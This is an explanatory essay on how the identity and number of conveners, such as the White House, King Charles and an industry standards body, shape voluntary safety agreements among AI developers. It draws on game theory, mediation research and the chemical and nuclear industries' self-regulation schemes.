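# How the Number and Identity of Conveners Affect Voluntary Safety Agreements Among AI Developers

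## What conveners do and why rival AI developers need one

A voluntary safety agreement is a set of safety promises that companies make, jointly or in parallel, although no law requires them to. Developers of advanced AI have made several. The White House collected pledges from leading companies in 2023, and the hosts of an AI summit in Seoul collected another set in 2024. Such agreements need a *convener*, a person or body that invites the rivals to negotiate, sets the agenda and usually announces the result. The convener may be a president, a regulator, a trade body, a charity or one of the companies. The companies' promises can depend on who the convener is and on whether another convener is holding talks at the same time.

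In the first week of December 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in three AI safety efforts at once. On 3 December the White House published deadlines for the accord that the three companies had signed in September with Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. One deadline was to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The next day King Charles III presented ten principles for responsible AI at an event attended by people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). Meanwhile Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own standards body, which they hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

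### Why companies that want caution may not get it

The heads of these companies say in public that they want more caution. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, used the king's event to ask for "time and space to get the science right". Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that OpenAI's Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September that his company would slow down. Game theory offers two explanations for why companies that all want caution might still need a president or a king to achieve it, and the convener has a different job in each.

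In this example, two developers, A and B, are each about to release a new model. Each can either take care, by holding its model back for some months of extra testing, or rush. The numbers are illustrative, and each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second.

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, a company does best by rushing while its rival waits:

| | B takes care | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
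| A rushes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B takes care, A gets 3 for taking care and 4 for rushing. If B rushes, A gets 0 for taking care and 1 for rushing. A does better by rushing in both cases, and so does B, so they both rush and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both took care. Talking doesn't fix this, because even if A fully believes B's promise to take care, A still gains by breaking its own.

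If a fine, a lost contract or public embarrassment took more than 1 point off the payoff from rushing, taking care would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Repetition can also help. Suppose the two companies face this choice with every new model, and each stops taking care for good once the other has cheated. A cheater then gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, while an honest company gets 3 each time. Honesty is the better choice as long as a company values the next round at least a third as much as the current one. But this only works if each company can see the other cheat and no single round is decisive, because a company that expects one model to win it the whole market has little reason to fear the next round.

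The other game is the *stag hunt*, also known as the assurance game. Here joint care is each company's favourite outcome, perhaps because a disaster at either one would bring regulators down on both:

| | B takes care | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A rushes | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A is sure that B will take care, A will too, since that gets A 4 rather than 3, but if A expects B to rush, A will rush and get 2 rather than 0. Both taking care and both rushing are therefore stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what the developers expect of each other. If A thinks B will take care with probability *p*, taking care is worth 4*p* to A on average and rushing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so A takes care only if *p* is above 2/3.

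That bar rises with the number of companies. Suppose there are six, as in the White House accord, and care is worthwhile only if the other five all take care too. A now needs the chance that all five will do so to exceed 2/3. If the five decide independently, A must be about 92% confident in each of them. Six companies that all sincerely want caution could easily lack that confidence.

Outsiders can't easily tell which game AI developers are playing. In both tables, each company prefers joint care to joint rushing, so a chief executive who calls for an industry-wide slowdown could be playing either game. Outsiders could tell the difference only by seeing what a company did once it was sure its rivals would hold back.

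The companies may also have different incentives. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first sought a framework together with the US government. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, says that a White House draft for a public-private regulator stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Meta and Nvidia may gain less from joint caution, but both signed the White House's voluntary accord the same month, so they may have objected to the regulator rather than to caution.

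An agreement among many companies also has to deal with *free riders*, companies that benefit from others' precautions without taking any themselves. If the leading developers avoid a disaster, public trust in AI holds up for every developer, including one that spent nothing on avoiding it. *Value-independent third-party orchestrators as catalysts of business collaboration*, by Pinnington, Lyons and Meehan, draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in 1965 that groups with many members hold together only with *selective incentives*, which reward those who take part or punish those who don't. The paper also cites an objection to Olson, that somebody has to pay for the incentives and members would rather leave that to others. An outside convener can get around this because a ceremony with a president or a king costs the host very little, may be worth a good deal to a company, and can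 be limited to those that sign.

### The jobs of a convener

Most research on conveners comes from public administration. McNamara and Morris (2012), in *More Than a One-Trick Pony*, describe a convener as someone who works among equal partners and cannot order them about. They borrow a list of four tasks from the earlier scholars Robert Agranoff and Michael McGuire: finding the participants and what each can bring, shaping the rules and norms of the group, winning agreement on common goals, and clearing away obstacles to cooperation. For an agreement among AI developers, the work comes down to six more concrete jobs:

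- Choosing whom to invite. In the stag hunt this settles whose behaviour the others can be sure of. A rival who stays outside remains a reason to rush.
- Setting the agenda. A convener who puts testing on the table and leaves out the pace of development has decided a good deal before anyone speaks.
- Drafting the text. Small choices of verb matter here. Under the White House deadlines the companies are to *hire* an auditor, but they only *aim to* hold a board meeting on compliance.
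- Carrying messages. A company may tell a third party in private what it would accept if its rivals did the same, when telling the rivals directly would weaken its hand.
- Checking compliance. In the prisoner's dilemma everything hangs on this, because a company that can cheat unseen will.
- Announcing the result. When all the companies promise on the same day and in public, each learns something about the others, and outsiders get a text to hold them to.

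Few conveners do all six themselves. The White House has left much of the checking to auditors the companies will hire. The king had help facilitating the discussions from the Ditchley Foundation, a charity that brings together American and European leaders. The foundation describes the principles as a way to foster a "human-centred" approach, not as a regulatory system, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

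Greenwood, in *The Powerful Role of Convener*, thinks it matters a great deal who does these jobs and how well, but Greenwood directs training at a centre for consensus-building and so has a professional interest in that view. McNamara and Morris studied a coastal programme in Virginia in which fifteen agencies, local governments and nongovernmental organisations worked together. A state executive order had named a lead agency without spelling out how the members should cooperate. The convener did the four tasks on the list, but also behaved like an ordinary manager in a hierarchy. So even among willing partners, persuasion wasn't the only tool in use. The case applies only partly to AI, because a developer that is careful may lose customers to its rivals, which isn't a risk between a conservation charity and a shellfish farm.

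### Convener, go-between, certifier, standards body

A convener brings the parties together, and three other roles are closely related. A *go-between*, or mediator, carries information and proposals between the parties once they are talking, but cannot impose terms. A *certifier* assures outsiders that a product, standard or company meets some requirement. A *standards body* has set procedures for agreeing technical or conduct rules.

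One body can hold several of these roles. The companies' planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would write standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would also certify outside auditors. According to 李, its working group is still debating whether the authority should also test models. Combining roles saves effort, but a convener that has publicly staked its reputation on an agreement has a reason to be lenient when it later certifies the members.

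### Four types of convener

Donna Wood and Barbara Gray, in *Toward a Comprehensive Theory of Collaboration* (1991), sorted conveners along two lines. One is whether the convener's influence rests on formal authority or on something informal, such as standing or expertise. The other is whether the parties asked for the convener or the convener stepped forward unasked. This gives four types, here with an AI example for each:

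| | The parties invite the convener | The convener appoints itself |
|---|---|---|
| Formal authority | *Legitimation*: the federally overseen body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted | *Mandate*: the White House, gathering six companies for its accord |
| Informal authority | *Facilitation*: the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded | *Persuasion*: King Charles, hosting companies over which he has no power |

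Conveners don't always stay in one category. The White House let the plan for a federally overseen body stall and told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Days after The Information reported this, the White House had six companies sign its own accord.

A convener with a mandate draws participants because of what it could do next. McCann and Gray (1986), in *Power and Collaboration in Human Service Domains*, argue that participation depends partly on the convener's power to create incentives for it. The White House has some of this power. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that it was considering turning the voluntary accord into binding regulation. A company that signs under those conditions may be trying to influence a future rule as much as promising to be careful.

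Conveners who rely on persuasion do so without such threats. *Conveners as champions of collaboration in the public sector* (2003) found that conveners behave much like champions of an innovation, using salesmanship and personal appeal. The paper studied one successful collaboration, between two South African government agencies, so it can't show how often these methods fail. In the king's case, Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI pointed to the prestige of Buckingham Palace and to Britain's position as an AI pioneer that isn't competing with the United States and China for the lead.

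A convener with formal standing may still not be accepted. *Challenges to Build up a Collaborative Landscape Management (CLM)* describes the Spreewald, a German region where the managers of the biosphere reserve were the obvious choice to coordinate land use, but local parties mistrusted them for putting conservation above everything else. A civic foundation seemed like a neutral substitute until people noticed that its membership reflected the same networks, including the reserve. An AI company might similarly doubt the neutrality of a standards body founded by three of its competitors.

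Rivals can also start talking without an outsider. *Drivers and Dynamics of Collaborative Governance in Environmental Management* lists self-organised partnerships, government pressure and outside conveners among the usual ways collaborations begin. According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the three companies were discussing a standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. An outside convener is therefore less necessary for starting talks among a few companies with similar views than for bringing in one that disagrees or making them all keep their word.

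### Two questions and three measures

The convener's identity affects which companies take part and what consequences they face if they refuse or cheat. Having several conveners can help or hurt. Several may reach companies that one would miss. Meta, for example, signed the White House accord but isn't among the founders of the planned standards authority. But in a stag hunt, each company then has to guess which of several agreements its rivals take seriously. Having several conveners also allows *forum shopping*, in which a company picks the convener or certifier it expects to treat it most favourably.

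Comparing the results means asking who joins, how demanding the promises are, and whether the companies keep them. Success on one measure can conflict with success on another, because demanding promises put some companies off and the easiest promise to keep is to carry on as before. How demanding a promise is should therefore be judged against what the company would have done without it. A company can meet the White House deadlines by hiring an auditor on 31 December, but, as Stan points out, nothing fixes when the auditor must finish the work. The king's principle that humans must always be in control of AI is very demanding, but it would be hard to tell when a company had broken it.

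How much a missing signature matters depends on whether the companies face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. If a convener can penalize cheating enough to solve the prisoner's dilemma for its members, five of six companies will be careful even if the sixth doesn't sign. In the six-company stag hunt above, one company staying out is enough to make the other five go back to rushing.

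## What a go-between adds to a bargain, and whether it must be neutral

One of a convener's six jobs is carrying messages, and whether a go-between helps depends on what kind of secret the two sides are keeping and on what the go-between itself wants. The job looks like the least useful of the six because the two sides can talk directly. If developer B would accept six weeks of safety testing before every release, it can tell developer A so itself. Economists and political scientists have studied for decades what a go-between adds, mostly with buyers and sellers or with countries close to war.

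### How private information makes bargains fail

*Private information* is anything relevant that one side knows and the other doesn't, such as the lowest price a seller would take or what a delay would cost a company. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied a simple bargain between a seller with one object and a potential buyer. Each side knows what the object is worth to itself, but only the range of values it might have for the other. The paper shows that if the two ranges overlap, no bargaining procedure can leave both sides free to refuse, run without outside money and still produce a sale every time the buyer values the object more than the seller does. This result applies to haggling, sealed offers, brokers and any procedure not yet invented.

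A buyer who admits to valuing something highly pays more for it, so buyers understate the most they would pay and sellers overstate the least they would accept. Sometimes they do this so much that they miss a deal both would have accepted.

Suppose both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Each side names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. A seller who values the object at 40 will ask for about 52, and a buyer who values it at 60 will offer about 48, so there is no sale, although both would have gained from trading at 50. Under this procedure, a sale happens only if the buyer's value is at least 25 above the seller's, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other voluntary procedure creates more value on average. About 44% of the worthwhile sales don't happen, but these are the least valuable ones, so the two sides lose only about 16%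 of the possible gains. To get every worthwhile sale, an outsider would have to pay in about 17 per bargain, which is as much as the two sides would gain on average if all those sales happened.

Two AI developers, A and B, bargaining over a testing period are in a similar position. B overstates how much the delay would hurt it, A understates how much it wants B to agree, and they may fail to agree on a testing period that both would have accepted. A convener can offer prestige, which can play a role similar to the outsider's payment.

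A convener can also remove the haggling. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, shows that when the two sides can only accept or refuse a fixed price, a well-chosen price captures at least half of the possible gains, as long as the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's value. In the example above, a fixed price of 50 captures three quarters of them. Presenting companies with a finished text to sign or refuse is much like setting a fixed price. The convener may lose some companies that would have signed a slightly different text, but nobody gains by exaggerating.

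### When a go-between adds nothing

A go-between without money or a fixed text has only words. Economists call statements *cheap talk* if they are free to make and bind nobody. *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay 2010) gives an example in which cheap talk fails. In this version, two countries dispute territory worth 100 points, and each has a 50% chance of winning a war over it. War would do 10 points of damage to country 1 and either 10 or 50 to country 2, which country 1 thinks are equally likely. Country 1 can demand 60, which country 2 will always accept, or all 100, which country 2 will accept only if war would do it 50 points of damage. Demanding everything is worth 70 on average, so country 1 does that and runs a 50% risk of war.

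Country 2 would say that war would cost it only 10 whether or not this was true, because being believed would save it 40 points of territory, so country 1 ignores the claim. Suppose country 2 talks privately to a go-between instead. If the go-between passes on what it hears and country 1 believes it, country 2 has the same reason to lie to the go-between. If country 1 doesn't believe it, nothing changes. Fey and Ramsay proved that this holds for a wide class of bargains that either side can leave, whatever the go-between wants and however it runs the talks. In these bargains, a go-between can help only if it knows something that the two sides didn't tell it. Their example is US envoy Robert Gates's 1990 mission to India and Pakistan, when he used American intelligence and the results of war games to show both governments what a war would do to them.

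A mediator's value also depends on how many options the listener has. *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (2023) covers cases where one side has all the information and tries to influence the other. In these cases, a trusted mediator adds nothing to long direct talks if the listener has only two possible actions. A company that can only sign or not sign is in roughly that position.

### What a go-between can do by holding back

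Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, reached a much more hopeful conclusion about go-betweens who know only what the parties tell them and cannot impose anything. As an illustration, with numbers worked out from their formulas, suppose two rivals are dividing a prize worth 100. If the talks fail they fight, which destroys 20 of it. Each side has a 60% chance of being strong and is otherwise weak, and only it knows which. Equally matched sides expect 40 each from a fight. A strong side expects 70 against a weak one, which expects 10. For two developers, the fight could be a race to release, and strength could be how good a company's unreleased model is.

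Splitting the prize equally every time won't work, because a strong side expects 52 from fighting a rival it knows nothing about. So the sides need to find out something about each other, but a weak side is tempted to claim that it is strong. The only thing that deters it is the risk that two sides who both claim strength will end up fighting. Under the best arrangements for each kind of talks, with direct talks limited to one honest exchange, the results are:

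| | Direct talks | Go-between who hears each side in private |
|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | 70–30 | 70–30 two times in three, otherwise 50–50 |
| Both strong | 50–50 one time in six, otherwise a fight | 50–50 four times in nine, otherwise a fight |
| Overall chance of a fight | 30% | 20% |

The go-between helps by sometimes proposing an equal split to a strong side and a weak one (second row) without telling the strong side that its rival is weak. A strong side that is offered 50 sees a one-in-three chance that its rival is weak, so fighting would be worth 50 on average and it loses nothing by accepting. This makes a claim of strength less profitable, which gives weak sides less reason to lie. The go-between can then deter lying while letting fewer pairs of strong sides fight. An arbitrator who could force terms on both sides would do no better than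 20%.

For this to work, the go-between has to meet each side privately and keep what it hears confidential. It also has to commit to walking away when both sides claim to be strong. Hörner and colleagues find that without that commitment, it does no better than direct talks. A politician who has already invited the press to a signing would find it hard to commit to walking away.

The advantage can also be narrow. In this example, a go-between helps only if each side's chance of being strong is between 50% and 67%. Below that range, direct talks work just as well, and above it, an equal split always works. But if a strong side would lose more by fighting another strong side than it would gain by fighting a weak one, a go-between helps whenever there is any risk of a fight.

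The two papers reach different conclusions because they involve different kinds of secrets. In Fey and Ramsay's model, country 2 hides its own cost of war, which doesn't affect what country 1 would get from fighting. In Hörner and colleagues' model, each side hides its strength, which affects what both would get, so keeping a rival uncertain can make it more cautious. AI developers have both kinds of secrets. The revenue B would lose from a delay doesn't affect what A would get from racing, so a go-between who merely asks B about it won't help. The size of B's lead with an unreleased model strongly affects A's prospects in a race, so a discreet go-between might be useful there.

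*The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (2023), which deals with a different kind of game, also concludes that any value a mediator adds must come from a particular kind of noise. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) gives an example in which competing firms set prices and each has private information about its own demand. Under certain conditions, the firms learn nothing from one another's public announcements, because each announces whatever would best influence its rivals. A mediator can still get honest reports by giving more informative recommendations to firms that admit to low demand. Similarly, a go-between for AI developers might give a developer that admits to bad safety test results a better picture of how its rivals are doing.

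### Would anyone believe the go-between?

A go-between may have its own information, for example from auditing a company's models. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, examined when the parties would believe such a go-between. He argued that for one common task it must not be neutral, contrary to the usual view.

In this example with invented numbers, developers A and B are negotiating a text on testing, and B wants it strict. A can accept the strict text, which is worth 4 to A, or press for a weaker one. If B is flexible, it accepts the weaker one and A gets 6. If B is firm, it walks out and A gets 0. A thinks there is a 20% chance that B is firm, so pressing has an expected value of 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 for A. Because this is more than 4, A presses, and the talks collapse one time in five.

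Now suppose there is a go-between who judges B correctly nine times in ten and only wants a deal. If it tells A that B seems flexible, A will press, and there is about a 3% chance that the judgement was wrong and B walks out. If it says that B is firm and A believes it, A will accept the strict text and the deal is certain. The go-between will therefore always say that B is firm. A can work this out, so it ignores the warning and presses even when the warning is true.

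A go-between who shares A's interests has no reason to exaggerate B's firmness. They want A to get the weaker text whenever B would accept it, so when they warn that B is firm, A believes them and accepts the strict text. The talks then collapse about 2% of the time instead of 20%, and A's average payoff rises from 4.8 to about 5.4. A go-between on B's side would be as useless to A as one who only wants a deal, because both would always say that B is firm.

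In Kydd's full model, A can choose among many possible offers, and the go-between can also be too biased toward A. If the go-between dislikes concessions much more than A does, it will hide B's firmness from A and let the talks break down.

Kydd illustrates the argument with two wars. In 1982 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." Haig admitted to sympathising with the British. In 1999 Russia, which was on Serbia's side, believed that NATO was preparing to invade. Its envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, went to Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milosevic, who accepted NATO's terms. NATO had also been bombing Serbia for months, so the messenger may not have made the difference. Kydd cites a critic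 who doubts both that Russia was still on Serbia's side and that the threat of invasion mattered.

The right go-between may be hard to find, because it has to favour A but know a lot about B, and people who know B well have often come to share its views. Haig's long association with British officials put him in a good position to judge whether Britain would fight, but it was also why the Argentines had no use for him as a messenger.

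### Vouching for both sides

Trusting a rival to keep its word is a separate problem from getting it to sign, and *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd 2006) found that it calls for a different sort of go-between, one without strong leanings towards either side. *The Honest Broker* (Kydd 2005), an earlier version, builds the model from the two games in the previous section. Trustworthy players have stag hunt payoffs, untrustworthy ones have prisoner's dilemma payoffs, and neither player knows which type the other is. The go-between has some evidence from how they behaved in the past, and privately tells each player whether the other can be trusted.

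In the previous section's two-company stag hunt, A took care only if it thought B was more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If each company thinks the other is only 60% likely to take care, both rush, even though both might be trustworthy. A go-between could change this by vouching for each to the other, but not if it only wants cooperation, because then it would vouch for anybody. A go-between on A's side would always tell B that A is trustworthy, since it wouldn't much mind if A took advantage of B, so B couldn't rely on its word. A could still believe what the go-between said about B, but that isn't enough in a stag hunt, where both sides need reassurance.

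At least in a single encounter, an effective go-between would rather see both companies rush than either one hold back while the other takes advantage. Kydd calls such a go-between *exploitation averse*. It has to care about the issue, prefer a moderate outcome, and not find a breakdown so terrible that it would say anything to prevent one.

Reputation can partly substitute for these qualities. In the repeated version of the model, the parties never again hire a go-between that vouched for someone who then cheated, so a go-between that values future work has a reason to be honest even if it has a limited bias or no view on the issue. Kydd mentions the private judges at medieval trade fairs, who kept records of merchants accused of wrongdoing so that traders could check a stranger's record before doing business.

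The same go-between could therefore suit one AI problem but not another. Kydd's 2003 model resembles a case where some companies want a strict text and are wondering whether to weaken it to keep Meta in. A warning that Meta will walk out is more believable from a safety campaigner, who would hate to see the text weakened, than from an official who wants as many signatures as possible. Agreeing to hold back new models for extra testing looks more like the 2006 model, because each company has to believe that the others aren't secretly breaking the agreement. An auditor with access to every company and a reputation to lose would be well suited to reassuring them, but the campaigner might not be.

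Among the conveners of AI developers, King Charles and the Ditchley Foundation are most like the go-betweens in these models, because they cannot threaten legislation as a government can.

### The record of peace mediation

Scholars have many cases on which to test these ideas. Hörner and colleagues cite a count showing that third parties mediated 30% of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and 46% of those from 1990 onwards. Rohner (2022), in *Mediation, Military and Money*, puts the literature on peace agreements and outside interventions at several hundred books and articles. That literature doesn't settle whether mediators should be neutral.

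Several studies have linked mediation to better results. William Dixon found this for the peaceful settlement of more than 600 disputes between states. Barbara Walter found that governments and rebels in civil wars were 39% more likely to bargain successfully with a mediator than alone. But many of these mediators did more than talk, and some were great powers that could offer aid or make threats. Fey and Ramsay went back to Dixon's data and separated mediators who only passed on information from those who did more. They report that in disputes between 1937 and 1985, mediators who only passed on information, and had no source of their own, had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. They also cite Burcu Savun, who found that mediators are effective to the extent that they have good outside information. But Kyle Beardsley has observed that few intermediaries both have better intelligence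 than the combatants and are willing to share it.

On bias the studies conflict:

- Patrick Regan found that neutral interventions went with longer conflicts than biased ones. Interventions are a wider category than mediation.
- Christopher Gelpi studied mediation by state leaders in crises from 1918 to 1988, and found that a challenger did worse when the mediator was its own ally. This fits Kydd's prediction that a biased mediator gets concessions from the side it favours. As Kydd acknowledges, though, the allies were often great powers that could use rewards and threats.
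- Isak Svensson argues that impartial mediators find it hard to offer credible security guarantees, while biased ones make sure that a deal protects their own side.
- Robert Rauchhaus, in *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* (2006), found with both a model and data that impartial mediators generally do better than biased ones. Mediation aimed at private information even did better than intervention by force or threats.

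Part of the disagreement is over definitions. Kydd points out that Rauchhaus calls a mediator neutral if its preferred outcome lies between the two deals on offer, whereas an unbiased mediator in Kydd's 2003 model doesn't care which deal the parties choose. Rauchhaus's neutral mediator is close to the moderate go-between who can build trust, so Kydd and Rauchhaus can both be right. Both also find that a mediator who cares only about peace is ineffective.

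A bigger problem for all of these studies is *selection bias*, because nobody assigns mediators to wars at random. Mediation would look better than it is if the parties who accept a mediator are already tired of fighting, and worse than it is if mediators go mostly to the worst conflicts. Comparisons of biased and neutral mediators have the same problem, since a great power with an interest in a war may choose the cases where it expects to succeed and leave the hopeless ones to neutral bodies. Some of Walter's 39% difference between wars with and without mediators may therefore have nothing to do with the mediators.

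Even if a go-between helps get an agreement signed, the agreement may not last. Hörner and colleagues quote Herbert Kelman's 1958 warning that a settlement reached through a mediator's leverage may be short-lived, because the parties are complying with the mediator and haven't changed their minds. AI agreements could have the same weakness if companies sign to please a host who then loses interest.

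### Mediation in the laboratory

Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researchers decide who gets a mediator. In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) had pairs of people play the game from *Mediation and Peace*. Each pair negotiated over how to share a resource. If they failed to agree, what they got depended on each player's strength, which only that player knew beforehand. Some pairs sent messages about their strength to each other before making demands. Others sent them to a mediator, who then recommended a division.

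People were significantly more honest with the mediator, as the theory predicts, but they didn't reach peaceful outcomes more often, even when the mediator was a computer running the theoretically best programme. Most players' departures from full honesty hurt them very little but produced a lot of extra conflict.

The example with the prize of 100 shows how this can happen. A weak side gets 42 on average whether it tells the truth or claims to be strong, so some might well lie. If one weak side in ten lies, a strong side offered 50 should think its rival slightly more likely to be weak, which makes fighting worth about 50.2. If every strong side then refused equal splits, the chance of a fight would rise from 20% to about 55%. Real companies would be at least as hard to predict as the people in the experiment, so a scheme that relies on everyone being exactly indifferent is unlikely to work.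 The extra honesty might still be useful if a go-between relied less on exact indifference.

### From wars to AI companies

Most of this research concerns two opponents, but the White House accord has six signatories. A go-between who vouches for each of six companies to the other five has to make thirty assurances and be credible in all of them. Companies also differ from countries in ways that make a go-between's job easier. An auditor can test a company's model, so a go-between may be able to show evidence, while a diplomat could only ask others to trust a government's resolve because nobody can test it. Companies can also sign contracts that a court will enforce, and they release new models repeatedly, which gives a go-between's reputation more chances to matter.

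The largest difference is that success for AI developers also depends on how demanding the text is, and a good go-between can make it weaker. When the alternative is war, almost any agreement is an improvement, and these studies mostly measure whether the parties reached one. If A in the earlier example instead thinks there is a 40% chance that B is firm, pressing is worth only 3.6 to A, compared with 4 for the strict text, so without a go-between A always accepts the strict text. With a trusted go-between who is right nine times in ten, A hears that B seems flexible in 58% of cases and presses in all of them. A's average payoff rises to about 4.9, but the companies agree on the strict text only 42% of the time and on the weaker one 54% of the time, and the talks collapse in the remaining 4%.

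## Industry bodies with and without the state behind them

Rivals can set up a body of their own instead of using an outside go-between, as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to do with their standards authority. American chemical makers, nuclear power companies and stockbrokers did this decades ago. The chemical makers' programme, Responsible Care, had almost no state power behind it. The nuclear companies' institute had a strong regulator behind it, and the law requires brokers to join theirs.

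### What an industry gains and loses by convening itself

An industry body starts with better information than most outsiders. Engineers who run chemical plants know where other engineers cut corners, and a company may show fellow specialists a problem it would hide from an official who could fine it. Members are also more likely to accept rules that people from their own industry wrote.

But the members pay for the body and usually run it, so they can stop it from being strict. Outsiders know this and may discount its praise. The body can't make a company join, and a company that dislikes the rules can leave. If the members agree to punish another member or to hold back their products, a court may treat them as a cartel.

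King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) describes two ways such a scheme can fail. In *adverse selection*, bad companies join to hide behind the good reputation of the rest. In *moral hazard*, members adopt the rules on paper but don't make the effort to follow them. Other scholars think that embarrassment among peers, shared values and the exchange of good methods can keep members honest without formal penalties. King and Lenox used Responsible Care to test these views against each other.

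### Responsible Care: a scheme without penalties

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body, launched Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so no company could repair its reputation alone.

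The association made the programme a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required certain procedures but did not specify how much pollution to cut. A company could meet the requirement for continuing waste reduction by using less office paper. Each company graded itself once a year, and nobody outside had to check. When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled anyone for failing to comply, and a member of its board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox partly blame competition law, which limits how far companies can jointly punish one another.

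King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that factories had to report to the Environmental Protection Agency. They compared the association's members with chemical companies outside it. The association had 130 members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and its members owned about a third of the facilities. To compare unlike plants, they weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and line of business.

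Companies were more likely to be members if they were large, well known, or dirtier than others in their line of business. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with its own record, but that test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The data are therefore good evidence that the programme didn't speed up members' improvement, but weaker evidence that it slowed it.

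The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. Non-members cut emissions faster after 1990, while members continued at their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention towards companies outside it. If so, some of the programme's benefit would count against it in a comparison of members with non-members. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, or had fewer easy cuts left to make.

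Later findings have been no more favorable. In several versions of one plant-level analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution intensity rose by 7–9% relative to that of non-members, while the average plant was cutting its own by about 6% a year.

The association changed the programme in response to criticism. By 2002 it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). It required third-party certification from 2005, according to *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019).

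Certification makes it harder for a member to inflate its own grade, but it doesn't by itself penalize a bad one. King argues in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective schemes tend to use impartial checks, often by third parties, and to rely on campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline members. This observation is about schemes in general, so we can't infer from it how much cleaner certification made chemical plants.

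### How a threat of regulation works

Trade bodies rarely have much power of their own and often rely on companies' fear of something worse. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public sees as untrustworthy, lacking self-control or inherently unsafe. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe a disaster such as Bhopal as the "stick" that pushes companies to join a voluntary programme, and note that regulators in Japan and Europe can use the threat of stricter rules for the same purpose.

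The threat of a new law gives companies more reason to join a voluntary scheme than to follow its rules. Suppose six companies each expect a new law to cost them 100. Without a voluntary scheme the chance of the law is 50%, and a scheme that all six follow would cut it to 20%. Following the rules costs each company 10, while the lower risk saves it 30 on average, so all six want the scheme to exist. But if one company secretly ignores the rules, the chance of the law rises by only 5 points, so that company saves 10 and loses 5 on average. All six can reason this way, and if they all cheat, the chance of the law returns to 50%.

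To deter cheating, the threat of punishment has to fall on the company that cheats. If inspectors catch cheating half the time and report it to a regulator that imposes a penalty of 20, the expected penalty is 10, which is enough to remove the incentive to cheat. The chemical companies in Responsible Care faced only a threat to the industry as a whole, because the public blamed all of them for any one company's accident.

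A threat of regulation also works only on companies that would dislike the regulation and believe the threat. Among AI developers, it should influence Meta and Nvidia, which opposed a public-private regulator, more than Anthropic, which has asked for rules. President Trump weakened the threat in September 2026 when he rejected the industry's calls for regulation. Later reports that the White House might make its voluntary accord binding will have restored some of the threat's credibility.

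### INPO: inspectors with a regulator behind them

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. US utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to an account of the institute in the files of the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), this was an unusual step because the companies gave a body they oversaw themselves enough authority to press any one of them to change. They had recognised that one operator's mistakes affected them all.

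INPO inspects plants with teams that include experienced staff on loan from other operators. It gives each plant a confidential numerical grade, and its inspectors report to the chief executive in person. Ellis, a former head of INPO, attributes its success to the involvement of chief executives, an exclusive focus on safety, support from the industry, independence and accountability. Ellis lists tough language, the grades, pressure from other companies and an effect on insurance rates under accountability.

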